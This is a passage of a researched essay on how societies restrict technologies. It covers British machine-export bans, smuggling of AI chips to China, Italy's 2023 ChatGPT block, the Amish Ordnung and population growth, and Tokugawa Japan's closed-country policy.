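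Many British industrialists also disliked the bans. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, they wanted to sell abroad and feared that foreigners who could not buy British machines would learn to build their own. Jeremy's *Damming the Flood*, based on government records, describes a policy that grew more contradictory and harder to enforce. Parliament let craftsmen leave freely from 1824 but restricted machine exports until 1843, even though those who left could build the machines abroad.

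The bans may have delayed American competition with Britain. Slater's machines started running about 19 years after the first successful water-powered cotton mill opened in England. But American manufacturers also lacked people with the right skills, which would have delayed them even if Britain had allowed everyone to leave.

### Smuggled AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This differs from a society giving up a technology, because China wants the chips and reselling them there is legal. A society that banned the chips for itself could also search for smuggled chips within its borders.

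*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have described cases that add up to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, but courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

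Smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to buy and $3,000 to smuggle. If smugglers risked losing only the chips, they could lose 27% of shipments at the lower resale price, or 45% at the higher one, and still break even. The United States relies heavily on the threat of prison to deter them. In October 2026, prosecutors charged a Californian chief executive with sending $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

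The largest case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. US authorities arrested its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors say the smugglers set up replica servers to show inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. Liaw is awaiting trial. In December prosecutors also charged a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Sam Shao, with using front companies to hide the real customers, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

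Trade records have helped reveal the smuggling, as they did in Fisman and Wei's study. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This time the missing records were on the exporting side, where the trade was illegal.

Tighter rules also created new business for smugglers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally in about three months after the United States restricted a weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025. That December, the US government said it would allow sales to China of some chips more powerful than the H20, including Nvidia's H200.

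Whether the controls failed depends on their aim. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI. Smuggled chips added roughly another 3%. The United States could therefore keep a large lead despite the smuggling. But the smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. If the aim had been to prevent anyone in China from training a powerful model, the controls would have failed.

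### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Blocking an online service is different because no goods have to cross the border. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, over privacy concerns. Italians could still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Using a VPN cost almost nothing, and users faced no penalty because the order was aimed at OpenAI.

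Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on an index from 0 to 100 on the first working day after the ban. Use of Tor bridges, another way to hide a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week.

The same paper found that programmers who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely to release software in the first two working days, but then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and three other countries, used broader measures, and found no significant overall fall in output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty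 code that they struggled to correct. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the block. Because the studies disagree, it is hard to say how much the block affected productivity. The block was also a mild test, since programmers could still use rival AI tools and the chatbots of 2023 were far weaker at programming than today's.

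The evidence on evasion is clearer, but the authority lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns, not because of evasion. The authority had leverage despite the VPNs because OpenAI wanted to operate legally in Italy. A society that wanted no AI at all would have nothing to offer such a company in return for its cooperation.

### Why information is harder to stop

If customs officers seize 90% of smuggled machines, only a tenth of the supply gets through. The same seizure rate is much less effective against information, because people can make more copies from a single one. If 20 people each try to bring in a file and each has a 90% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With 50 people it is over 99%.

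People can also get around a ban on machines by taking their data to machines abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home. To stop them, a border guard would have had to recognise what was on an ordinary hard drive.

A downloaded model still needs hardware to run, so a government that cannot keep the file out can try to control the chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But if the computing power needed for a given task keeps halving every eight months, a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 in four years. Smugglers have already moved that many in a single operation, which Epoch AI lists as involving 1,776 H100s.

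### When a leak is harmless

Some bans can work despite a good deal of smuggling because the harm depends on how much of the banned product is used in total. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and sprays. Smugglers brought thousands of tonnes a year into the United States in the 1990s. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and scientists who measured the air traced much of the increase to eastern China. They fell after the Chinese government cracked down, and the ozone layer has kept recovering. Substitutes also became available, so few people would pay much for CFCs.

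A limit on contact with foreigners can survive some smuggling too, as Tokugawa Japan's did. If a society bans AI to preserve human work and teaching, a few thousand people secretly using a foreign chatbot will not change its way of life, but others may feel forced to copy them. Students who do their own homework may fall behind classmates who cheat, and a shopkeeper may lose customers to a rival who secretly uses AI to prepare accounts. The ban could then become ineffective even if it remained law.

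For other technologies, a single leak may be enough to defeat a ban. One sample of a dangerous virus can be grown into many, and one copy of an AI model that can help design such a virus can be shared with anyone who has the hardware to run it. A society that bans such a model for safety cannot accept the 10% leakage that would be a great success for a ban on CFCs. It would have to inspect computers as well as borders, and it would still be exposed to what people abroad did with the model.

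## Why have Amish limits on technology lasted?

The Amish are a Christian group that began in Switzerland in 1693 and moved to North America in the 18th and 19th centuries. They have no border where they can stop forbidden goods. They live among other Americans, speak English with them, and could buy a car or a smartphone within a day. Yet they have grown from several thousand people in 1910 to more than 400,000, and they still travel by horse and buggy.

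### How a congregation decides

An Amish congregation, or district, usually has 20 to 40 households. Each has its own Ordnung, a set of mostly unwritten rules about matters such as dress, technology and leisure. Members promise to obey it at baptism, which they choose as adults, and reaffirm it twice a year before communion, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*. Communion cannot go ahead until they agree, as Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* explains. Baptised men and women have equal votes, but the bishop controls the agenda and can hold up a change or let it spread by ignoring it. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* describes both tactics.

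Members often start using a new technology before the church has ruled on it. Others watch what happens, sometimes in a neighbouring district, and after some months or years the church either gets used to the technology or asks its users to stop. An Amishman from Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, whose talk appears in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference* (2013), said that change usually comes gradually and often by default, while the ministers mostly try to slow it down.

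Amish households in Lancaster County installed telephones in the early 1900s but disconnected them in 1910, after gossip over the lines caused a series of quarrels. Families still needed to make some calls, so they put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved their phones closer to their workshops, though some still advertise a single half-hour in the morning when they will be by the phone.

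In the early 1990s, Amish builders began using mobile phones on sites that had no landline. The phones were gaining acceptance until they came with internet access, which the churches already forbade. Nolt visited districts in three states where members had given up their mobile phones for a wireless box that connects to an ordinary cordless phone. Members can take the box to a building site, but it carries only calls and is too big to hide in a pocket.

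The Amish object mainly to owning cars, because they worry that a family with a car will scatter. Peaceful Societies notes that buggies also keep people more equal, since they look much alike and all go at about 10 or 12 miles an hour. Members worry that a house with mains sockets in every room is ready for any appliance, so the family no longer has to decide about each one. Batteries, bottled gas and compressed air can power only the things the church has approved. Rules on tractors vary more. Some districts allow them all, some forbid them all, and some allow only steel-wheeled ones, which cannot go on the road. Others let a farmer run a tractor at the barn but not in the field.

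An Amish family may hire a neighbour to drive them, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights. Nolt argues that such arrangements, which outsiders sometimes call hypocrisy, serve the main purpose of the rules, which is to keep people dependent on one another. Someone who has to book and pay for a driver will still get to a hospital but is less likely to go to town for the evening. The rules are strictest where children spend their time. A school may have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump, while a builder working far from home can use power tools that the church would not allow in a workshop beside the house.

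### Large families and high retention

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in 3,285 districts in North America in June 2026. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church.

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2025* gives a doubling time of about 20 years for the Amish population. That fits its population figures, which rise from 177,910 in 2000 to 410,955 in 2025 and imply a doubling time of just under 21 years. Growth since 2017 implies about 22 years. The latest annual increase, 2.5%, would imply 28 years, but a single year's estimate is not very reliable.

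Almost all of this growth comes from births. A study of about 90% of the Amish population found only 154 converts in nearly a century, according to Amish America's *Study*, and many of them later left. A community like this grows if each couple raises more than two children who stay:

children per couple × retention rate / 2 > 1

If couples have 5.5 children and 85% of those children stay Amish, each generation is about 2.3 times as large as the one before. With generations about 27 years apart, the population doubles every 22 years, close to the actual rate. This calculation ignores early deaths and people who never marry, which would lower the result a little.

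If couples had 1.6 children, a typical figure for a rich country, the same retention rate would make each generation about a third smaller than the last (a ratio of 0.68). The community would shrink even if every child stayed. With 5.5 children per couple, the Amish could lose more than 60% of each generation before their numbers fell.

Stricter Amish groups have larger families and keep more of their children in the church. The table covers three affiliations in Ohio, which are groups of districts with similar rules. The 2005 retention rates come from *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* (Hickey, 2011). The birth figures, for women aged 45 and over in the Holmes County area, come from *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* (Troyer, 2022).

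| Affiliation | Retention rate | Births per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Order (least strict) | 60% | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Old Order | 86% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Andy Weaver (strictest of the three) | 97% | 7.8 | 3.8 |

If these rates continued, the strictest of these groups would make up a growing share of the Amish. The Swartzentruber Amish, who are stricter still, averaged 10.4 births. In *Amish Population Pyramids*, Colyer, Stein and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in the ages of church members. Younger age groups were larger than older ones in the Old Order and Andy Weaver churches, as in other fast-growing populations, while the New Order's age groups were more even in size. The New Order may therefore be growing more slowly than the table suggests, perhaps because its younger women are having fewer children than their mothers did.

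### Why most children stay

Retention used to be lower. In the Geauga settlement in north-east Ohio, about 30% of children born between 1928 and 1937 left the Amish, compared with about 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967 (Greksa and Korbin, 2002, *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*). In a small Illinois settlement split by factions, 51% of adults left between 1936 and 1966, though that estimate covers only 36 families.

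Between 1973 and 1993, the share of household heads in Geauga who farmed fell from 31% to 17%, and factory and lumber work became the most common occupation. Young people were meeting more outsiders at the age when they had to decide whether to join, yet fewer left, so seclusion does not explain the improvement in retention. In Lancaster County, however, the move away from farming did lead more people to leave.

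Hickey argues that leaving became harder because the outside world changed. Amish children finish school at about 14, which became a bigger handicap as other Americans got more schooling and employers came to expect it. American life also moved further from Amish values, so it may have seemed more threatening. The timing fits, but Hickey points out that nobody can test the effect of schooling directly, because there is no group of Amish people who went to high school for comparison. Schooling also can't explain why some affiliations lose more children than others, since children in all of them leave school at the same age.

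The affiliations differ most over shunning, the penalty for members who break their baptismal vow. Other members may not eat with a shunned person or accept gifts from them. Shunning can last a few weeks or indefinitely, but it ends if the person repents before the congregation. The Andy Weaver churches permanently shun any member who leaves. Old Order practice varies, and the New Order does not shun people who join another Bible-believing church. Churches cannot formally shun someone for leaving before baptism, though relatives may still keep their distance.

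The group that shuns most loses the fewest children, but this comparison probably overstates how much shunning reduces these losses, because families chose which church to join. The Andy Weaver and New Order churches broke away from the Old Order in 1954 and 1958, and the parents who chose the strictest church may have been the most determined to keep their children Amish.

### Do the rules screen people or support families?

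The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained the success of strict churches by comparing them to clubs. Members benefit from one another's efforts, such as rebuilding a neighbour's barn after a fire, so a member who takes help but gives none weakens the group. Strict rules about dress and leisure drive away the half-committed and leave the remaining members with fewer other ways to spend their time.

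Choy (2016), in *Religion and the Family*, tested the idea that strict rules screen people out. If they did, the strictest churches should lose more children in at least some groups. But in every subgroup of Holmes County children that Choy examined, the Andy Weaver churches lost the fewest. Strict rules might still deter outsiders from joining, and they might still lead members to put more effort into the group, which is the other half of Iannaccone's theory.

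Choy's own explanation is that the church helps parents get their adult children to look after them, which parents cannot do alone. Parents would like to make an inheritance depend on this care, but they love their children, so a threat to disinherit a neglectful son is hard to believe. The congregation cannot see how much care each child gives, but it can see who has left and press parents to disinherit them. Children who stay have little schooling and limited technology, so they earn less from paid work and spend more time on their families.

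In simplified form, a child stays if

income inside + inheritance > income outside − cost of being shunned

Suppose someone would earn $1 million over a lifetime inside the community and $1.2 million outside. Losing a $150,000 inheritance by leaving would not be enough to keep them there, but it would be if they were also willing to give up $100,000 to avoid shunning.

The theory predicts that fewer children of richer parents will leave the Amish. Choy followed children who were aged 8 to 16 in 1988 and found that 14.7% had left by 2010. Children whose family's buildings were worth twice as much were about 5 percentage points less likely to leave. Wealth made no clear difference to whether children moved to another Amish settlement, which the church allows. Choy warns that this second result is weak evidence because rich parents can also help pay for a move.

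Wealthier families may keep more of their children simply because a child with eight years of schooling does better taking over a parent's workshop than looking for a job elsewhere, even if nobody threatens anything. Choy thinks it implausible that investments pay better inside the community, since Amish rules hold productivity back. But limited schooling also lowers what people could earn outside. The data show that families with more to pass on lose fewer children, but not whether those children are responding to a threat or an opportunity.

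### Where the dissenters go

Amish people who are dissatisfied with their Ordnung can live under looser rules without abandoning their religion. They can move to a less strict district, and Old Order members can usually join the Mennonites, a related church with far fewer restrictions, without being shunned. Cory Anderson, a demographer, told Penn State that even those who leave tend to stay close to Amish communities.

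The option to leave probably protects the rules, because people who would have campaigned for cars can join a church that already has them, as Hirschman's theory of exit and voice would predict. In 1927 a group in Somerset County, Pennsylvania, broke away under Bishop Moses Beachy and soon adopted cars and electricity, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AMISH TIMELINE*.

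The official population figures exclude the Beachy Amish because they drive. Churches that accept the car drop out of the count, so the record of Amish restraint looks better than it would if it included every group that started out Amish, though the remaining churches have still grown.

The Quakers had a similar way of life around 1800, with plain clothes and strict discipline, but lost it over the following century. Hickey thinks one reason is that they were strict and lenient at the wrong times. Quaker children were members from birth, so they had no chance to try another life first and never formally decided to join. Those expelled for breaking a rule could usually keep their friends and family. Amish teenagers have a few years of relative freedom from about the age of 16, and only then make a promise that has serious consequences if they break it. Quakers also differed less from their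 neighbours, so Hickey doubts that a formal promise alone would have kept many more of them. But Hickey thinks a period of freedom followed by a promise with serious consequences might have helped them keep more of their young people and their way of life.

### What the Amish get from their neighbours

The Amish live within a society that uses the technologies they refuse, and that society supplies much of what they lack. Their schools do not produce doctors, so they have none of their own. *Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* notes that the communities it covered use modern medicine and outside practitioners. Non-Amish drivers take them on long journeys, and some parents ask children who have left the church to run errands by car. Their shops and building crews sell to customers whose incomes come from an economy with computers and grid electricity. They do not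 serve in the military, but the American armed forces protect them.

They also depend on legal exemptions. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled in favor of three fathers whom Wisconsin had fined $5 each for keeping their children out of school after the eighth grade. State law required attendance until 16. The Court held that the fathers' religious freedom outweighed the state's interest in another year or two of schooling, partly because the Amish already prepared their children well for life in their own community. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the Court should have asked what the children wanted. Congress had already exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, the national pension system, on the understanding that their churches would support them.

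Disputes with the authorities continue. CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* (2026) covered a Minnesota conflict in which critics accused a county of criminalising "being Amish". Later that month, WORLD's *Amish ask Supreme Court to protect religious rights* (2026) reported a new appeal to the Court.

The Amish are easy for other Americans to tolerate because they make up only about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada, pay most taxes and threaten nobody. A less tolerant government could end their way of life by making their children attend high school. The Amish who stayed in Europe did not prosper, and their last congregation disbanded in 1937.

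### From farms to chatbots

Amish limits on technology have lasted partly because the Amish have changed them. Until the 1970s, Amish families in Lancaster County hoped to buy a farm for each son. Then land prices doubled or tripled in less than 15 years while the population kept growing. In a talk published by Amish America, an Amishman said a family could no longer buy a Lancaster farm and pay for it by farming. Men started businesses or took building work, and the church adjusted its rules afterwards. By 2005 the county had 1,600 Amish-owned businesses, according to *Plain Technology* (Tenner, 2005).

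In Geauga, factory work was once grounds for expulsion. Accepting it let more families stay near their relatives, because a wage earner needs only 2 to 4 acres for horses, while a farmer needs 40 to 60. Factory work may also slow population growth. Troyer found that Old Order farming families averaged 6.9 births and nonfarming families 5.9, though both figures are far above what the community needs to grow.

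These changes have kept the Amish from falling far behind in wealth. In Choy's data, the median Amish household in the Holmes County settlement owned buildings worth $60,729 in 1988, while the median Ohio home was worth $60,957. The comparison is rough, since the Amish figure may include barns and workshops, but it suggests that a young person choosing whether to join faced a much smaller income gap than the one between East and West Germany.

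Business also brings pressure to use computers. For about 20 years, one supplier has sold Amish and other "Plain" businesses a restricted computer with office, design and trip-planning software. The seller told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that sales were about 400 a year. Customers were delighted at first, but some communities banned the machine because it was too much like an ordinary computer.

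AI is starting to reach the Amish in the same way. Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) describes an Old Order church in Holmes County that forbids smartphones and social media but allows e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. One of its ministers, Daniel Wengerd, used a chatbot to write a Valentine's message to his wife. According to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old whose church also bans smartphones, called ChatGPT's telephone number from a flip phone to research an excavating machine for an employer.

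Few Amish people have tried generative AI. Marcus Yoder, who works at a local Amish and Mennonite heritage centre, estimated that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have used it. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. But rules about devices are less effective when people can reach a chatbot by phone. Neighbours can see a smartphone, but they cannot tell whether someone on a flip phone is talking to a supplier or a chatbot. A church that wanted to limit AI would need a rule about the service itself, which would be harder to enforce.

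### What a whole country could copy

A country could decide on a technology as the Amish do, by trying it in a few places first and judging it by its effects on families and neighbourhoods as well as on output. It could also separate use from ownership, for example by letting hospitals send scans to a foreign AI system while banning AI assistants at home, though it would still depend on the foreign supplier.

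Most countries could sustain the Amish rate of loss, which is 15% of each generation. That is roughly 0.5% of the population a year, well under half the rate at which East Germans were leaving before the Berlin Wall. But a country with 1.6 children per couple would lose even more people to low birth rates than to emigration. To keep its population steady at 85% retention, it would need almost one immigrant for every two native-born people who stayed. The Amish attract hardly any converts, though a country that asked newcomers to give up less might attract more.

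Enforcement would be harder to copy. An average Amish district has about 130 people, who worship in one another's homes and notice a new antenna. A country of 10 million would need nearly 80,000 such groups, and many of its citizens would not share a religion or want to police their neighbours. It would have to rely on inspectors and courts instead. Shunning would also work poorly in a city, where someone could easily find new friends. It also raises the same doubts about free consent as other practices that make leaving hard.

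A country also could not end school at 14 and leave medicine and defence to its neighbours. It would have to train its own doctors, engineers and soldiers, and more education would let them earn more abroad. If it bought these services from a richer partner instead, it would have less protection than the Amish, who can vote in American elections and sue their government.

Amish rules can also vary by district. A family that wants a tractor can move to a district that allows it, while other districts keep their ban. A country that refused a technology to protect local ways of life could let its regions differ in the same way. That would not work for a technology that could cause a catastrophe, because a single permissive region could endanger all the others.

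## How did Tokugawa Japan limit foreign technology, and what ended it?

Unlike the Amish, who live among people who don't follow their rules, Japan's rulers kept such people at a distance. From 1603 to 1868 the Tokugawa family governed Japan as shoguns, military rulers who acted in the emperor's name. For more than 200 of those years their government, the shogunate, admitted few foreigners and forbade almost all Japanese people to leave. Most Western technology didn't reach Japan either, though keeping it out was rarely the aim.

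### The edicts of the 1630s

In 1633 the shogunate banned travel abroad without its permission, and in 1635 it banned Japanese ships from going abroad at all. The 1635 order set the death penalty for anyone who tried to leave secretly or who came home after living overseas, according to the text in Milestone Documents' *Japan's Closed Country Edict*. The ban on returning stranded Japanese traders who had settled in South-East Asia. The order also promised rewards to people who informed on Christian priests.

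In 1637 villagers near Nagasaki, many of them Christians, rebelled against their lords, and the shogunate needed an estimated 120,000 troops to defeat them. It blamed Catholic influence and expelled the Portuguese in 1639. The Portuguese colony of Macau sent envoys the next year to ask for trade to resume, and the shogunate executed 61 of the mission's 74 members.

The Dutch could stay because they were Protestants who traded without preaching. In 1641 the shogunate moved them to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, where only merchants acting for the shogunate's treasury could buy their goods. Chinese merchants sent more ships but had hardly more freedom. From 1689 they had to live in a walled compound of 229 by 133 metres, which held more than 2,000 people a year, according to *The Nagasaki Trade of the Tokugawa Era* (Cullen, 2017).

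### How closed was Japan?

Historians long described this system as *sakoku*, or "closed country". Toby argued in *State and Diplomacy in Early Modern Japan* (1984) that the isolation was far from complete, and that the shoguns used foreign relations to strengthen their legitimacy and protect the country. Arano's *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan* describes four "portals" to the outside world.

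| Portal | Who ran it | Main partners |
|---|---|---|
| Nagasaki | The shogunate | Dutch and Chinese merchants |
| Tsushima | The local lord | Korea |
| Satsuma | The local lord | The kingdom of Ryukyu (now Okinawa), and China through it |
| Matsumae | The local lord | The Ainu people in the north |

The lord of Tsushima kept a trading station in the Korean port of Pusan. Korea sent 12 diplomatic missions to the shoguns between 1607 and 1811, and Ryukyu sent 18 between 1634 and 1850. Japanese officials began calling the "closed country" policy a sacred ancestral law only around 1800, when European ships were arriving more often, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450-1770*.

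Cullen thinks the idea of four portals makes foreign trade sound larger than it was, because historians have overstated Tsushima's trade and the northern trade was domestic. In the surviving figures, Nagasaki's exports by the mid-1840s were worth only about 1.2 cents a year per person in Japan, and its imports about 0.4 cents. Japan had regular dealings with its neighbours, but by then its economy was almost self-sufficient.

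### Was this restraint about technology?

The shogunate's first concern was political control. The Tokugawa had defeated their main rivals in 1600 but left many of them in charge of their own lands. A lord who traded abroad could earn money, buy weapons and find allies, so the shogunate limited foreign trade to itself and a few authorised lords. Catholic missionaries posed a similar danger because they had foreign backing and won followers among the lords. The shogunate also wanted to avoid trouble with China, where the Manchus were taking power.

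Saving precious metals later became a motive for limiting trade. Japan paid for Chinese silk with silver, and Cullen finds that trade kept growing after the edicts until it peaked in 1661. Silver and then copper ran short, and the shogunate set ceilings on trade in 1685 and 1715.

None of these motives was an objection to a technology, but a few rules restricted technologies directly. The shogunate limited the building of large ships, which a lord could have used for war or trade. In 1721 it also forbade craftsmen to make new kinds of goods, mainly to discourage luxury. Otherwise, Japan lacked most Western machines because few people had seen one and hardly anyone could import one. Japan is therefore a better example of a government limiting contact than of a society rejecting a technology it knows well.

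### Did Japan give up the gun?

Guns look like an exception. Japanese armies used them in large numbers in the late sixteenth century. In 1979 Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan then went back to the sword and was almost free of guns for over 200 years. Perrin thought this proved that people can control technology. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979) questioned whether an odd case from a closed, peaceful feudal society could prove such a broad claim.

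Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their evidence, much of it from local gun registers. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586 by 1836. After the rebellion of 1637, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, but the next lord gave them back.

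Villagers used guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. Domains kept registers of the guns, and villages decided who could use them. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish. Lords and protesting villagers had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, adds that guns became farm tools for some owners and ceremonial objects for others.

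Perrin was right that Japanese gunmaking had changed. The shogunate controlled the main gunsmiths and had to approve their sales, and the number of gunsmiths in Sakai, a major centre, fell from 82 at its peak to about 20 by 1715. Japanese weapons hardly improved for two centuries. With no wars to fight, the shogunate had little reason to pay for better guns, and it did not want the lords to have them. This arms control between former enemies left Japan's weapons badly outdated by the time a foreign enemy arrived.

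### Foreign books and Dutch learning

The shogunate banned Chinese books by Jesuit missionaries in 1630, including works on mathematics and astronomy, because they might spread Christianity. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune, who wanted a more accurate calendar, relaxed the ban for books that did not promote the religion. He later ordered two scholars to study Dutch.

"Dutch learning" grew slowly after that. In 1771 a group of doctors watched a dissection in Edo (now Tokyo) and found that the drawings in a Dutch anatomy book matched the body better than Chinese texts did. They published a translation three years later. Others studied map-making, clocks and telescopes. In 1811 the shogunate opened its own translation office.

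The government wanted this knowledge but also wanted to control it. In 1828 it discovered that Philipp Franz von Siebold, a German doctor working for the Dutch at Dejima, had obtained maps of Japan. It expelled Siebold, and the court astronomer who had supplied the maps died in prison.

Very little of what scholars learned reached farms or workshops. Around 1850 the Japanese still spun cotton by hand, as Europeans had a century earlier, and made iron in small batches by methods like those of fifteenth-century Europe. One exception was the Saga domain, which in 1850 used a Dutch book to build a furnace for casting iron cannon. It had a military reason, because Britain had defeated China a few years before.

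### What did closure cost?

Japan's sudden opening allowed Bernhofen and Brown (2005) to estimate what the country had lost by trading so little. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, they collected Japanese prices from 1851–53, before the country opened, and trade records from 1868–75, when it traded almost freely. They used these to estimate how much more income Japan would have needed in the early 1850s to afford what trade would have given it.

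Their method values the later trade at the earlier prices:

gain from trade ≤ value of imports at old prices − value of exports at old prices

Suppose Japan exports silk that would have sold for 100 gold coins before the opening, and imports cloth that would have cost 150. Trade has made Japan at most 50 coins better off. The gain may be smaller, because each extra bale of silk may cost more to produce than the last.

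Japan's estimated gain was about 0.22 *ryō*, a gold coin, per person. Nobody recorded national income at the time, so Bernhofen and Brown tried several estimates, from 2.4 to 4.1 *ryō* per person, which put the gain between 5.4% and 9.1% of income. They conclude that it was at most 8 or 9%. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from woollen cloth and muskets. This is the least certain part of the estimate, because Japan did not produce the woollens or the Western muskets, and Bernhofen and Brown inferred their old prices from the small amounts the Dutch had sold.

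A cost of 8% is not much more than the 5% or so that Americans lost under Jefferson's embargo, and Japan had got used to it over two centuries. Opening to trade also hurt some people. Imported cotton may have pushed up to a fifth of the workforce out of making textiles, and one study found that the real wages of urban day labourers halved.

But this estimate covers only the gain from exchanging goods, not the gain from foreign technology, because Japan imported almost no machinery in its first 15 years of open trade. The economist Richard Huber had earlier estimated the benefit of opening at as much as 65%, but he relied on urban wages and included years when Western technology was arriving. Bernhofen and Brown reject his estimate as a measure of the gains from trade.

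Growth rates give a rough idea of what foreign technology was worth to Japan. Output per person grew by perhaps 0.15% to 0.4% a year under the late Tokugawa, and by about 1.5% a year in the late nineteenth century. Over 40 years, growth of 0.4% raises output per person by 17%, while growth of 1.5% raises it by 81%. Foreign technology was only part of the reason for the difference, since Japan also had a new government that invested heavily. Still, Japan probably lost far more in the long run from slower growth than from the trade it gave up.

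### From the Opium War to open ports

Russian traders and British and American whalers had been approaching Japan for decades, and in 1825 the shogunate ordered coastal defenders to fire on foreign ships. Then Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. News of the war alarmed the shogunate, which in 1842 told its officials to give foreign ships food and fuel and send them away peacefully.

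In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into the bay near Edo with four warships and demanded a treaty. Some officials wanted to accept the demand until Japan was strong enough to resist, while others feared that giving in would encourage the lords to rebel. Perry returned with a larger fleet in early 1854, and the shogunate agreed to supply American ships at two ports. It allowed general trade only in the treaties of 1858, after the American envoy Townsend Harris had warned that British and French fleets might soon come from China.

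Trade began on 4 July 1859. Exports reached 17 cents per person in 1860, about 14 times the level of the 1840s. By 1869 the real price of Japanese silk products had doubled, while many goods Japan now imported had become 30–75% cheaper, according to a later summary by Bernhofen and Brown. Western governments made Japan cap its import taxes at 5%. When some lords resisted, Western warships shelled the capital of the Satsuma domain in 1863 and the coast of the Chōshū domain in 1864.

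Military technology arrived first. The shogunate lifted its ban on large ships within months of Perry's first visit, and in 1855 it opened a naval school with Dutch instructors. Romanchev (2024), in *Ruzh'ya dlya samurayev*, notes that the Japanese used the many Western guns they imported in a civil war instead of against foreigners. Satsuma and Chōshū used them to help overthrow the shogunate in 1868. Many of their supporters had wanted to expel the foreigners, but the new government adopted Western methods much faster than the shogunate had. Japan's first railway opened in 1872, and imports of industrial machinery began to grow in the second half of the decade.

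### Was the system failing before Perry came?

Japan had become less dependent on trade because its farmers had learned to produce silk, sugar, cotton and ginseng that the country used to import. Trade was therefore not weakening the system, and if the Dutch had threatened to stop trading, Japan would have had almost nothing to lose. The Dutch accepted their small island and a compulsory trip to Edo to thank the shogun because they were the ones who wanted the trade.

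Smuggling did more damage, though historians disagree about its extent. Arano writes that rampant smuggling helped drive Nagasaki into decline after 1685, until new rules in 1715 restored order for more than a century. Cullen thinks historians have too readily assumed that smuggling was widespread, but agrees that Satsuma ignored the limits on its trade with Ryukyu and that the shogunate could not enforce them. That trade enriched Satsuma, which later helped overthrow the shogunate. The illicit trade therefore contributed to the outcome the shogunate had feared, but only after foreign pressure had weakened the shogunate.

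Admiration for Western knowledge was growing, but scholars of Dutch learning mostly worked for the shogunate or the lords, and they were too few to force a change. Perry's arrival made the government value such knowledge more, as the case of Manjirō shows. He was a shipwrecked fisherman who had gone to school in Massachusetts, and he came home in 1851, when the law still prescribed death for returning. Officials questioned him for months and let him live. After Perry arrived, the shogunate summoned him to Edo and made him a samurai.

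Japan had refused peaceful requests for nearly two centuries, which is the clearest evidence that opening the country took a military threat. It turned away an English ship in 1673 and Russian envoys in the early 1800s. In 1844 the Dutch king wrote to recommend opening the country, and the shogunate declined. Two years later the American commodore James Biddle arrived with two warships and asked for trade. The shogunate refused, and Biddle, who had orders not to use force, left. Perry was willing to threaten force, and he got a treaty.

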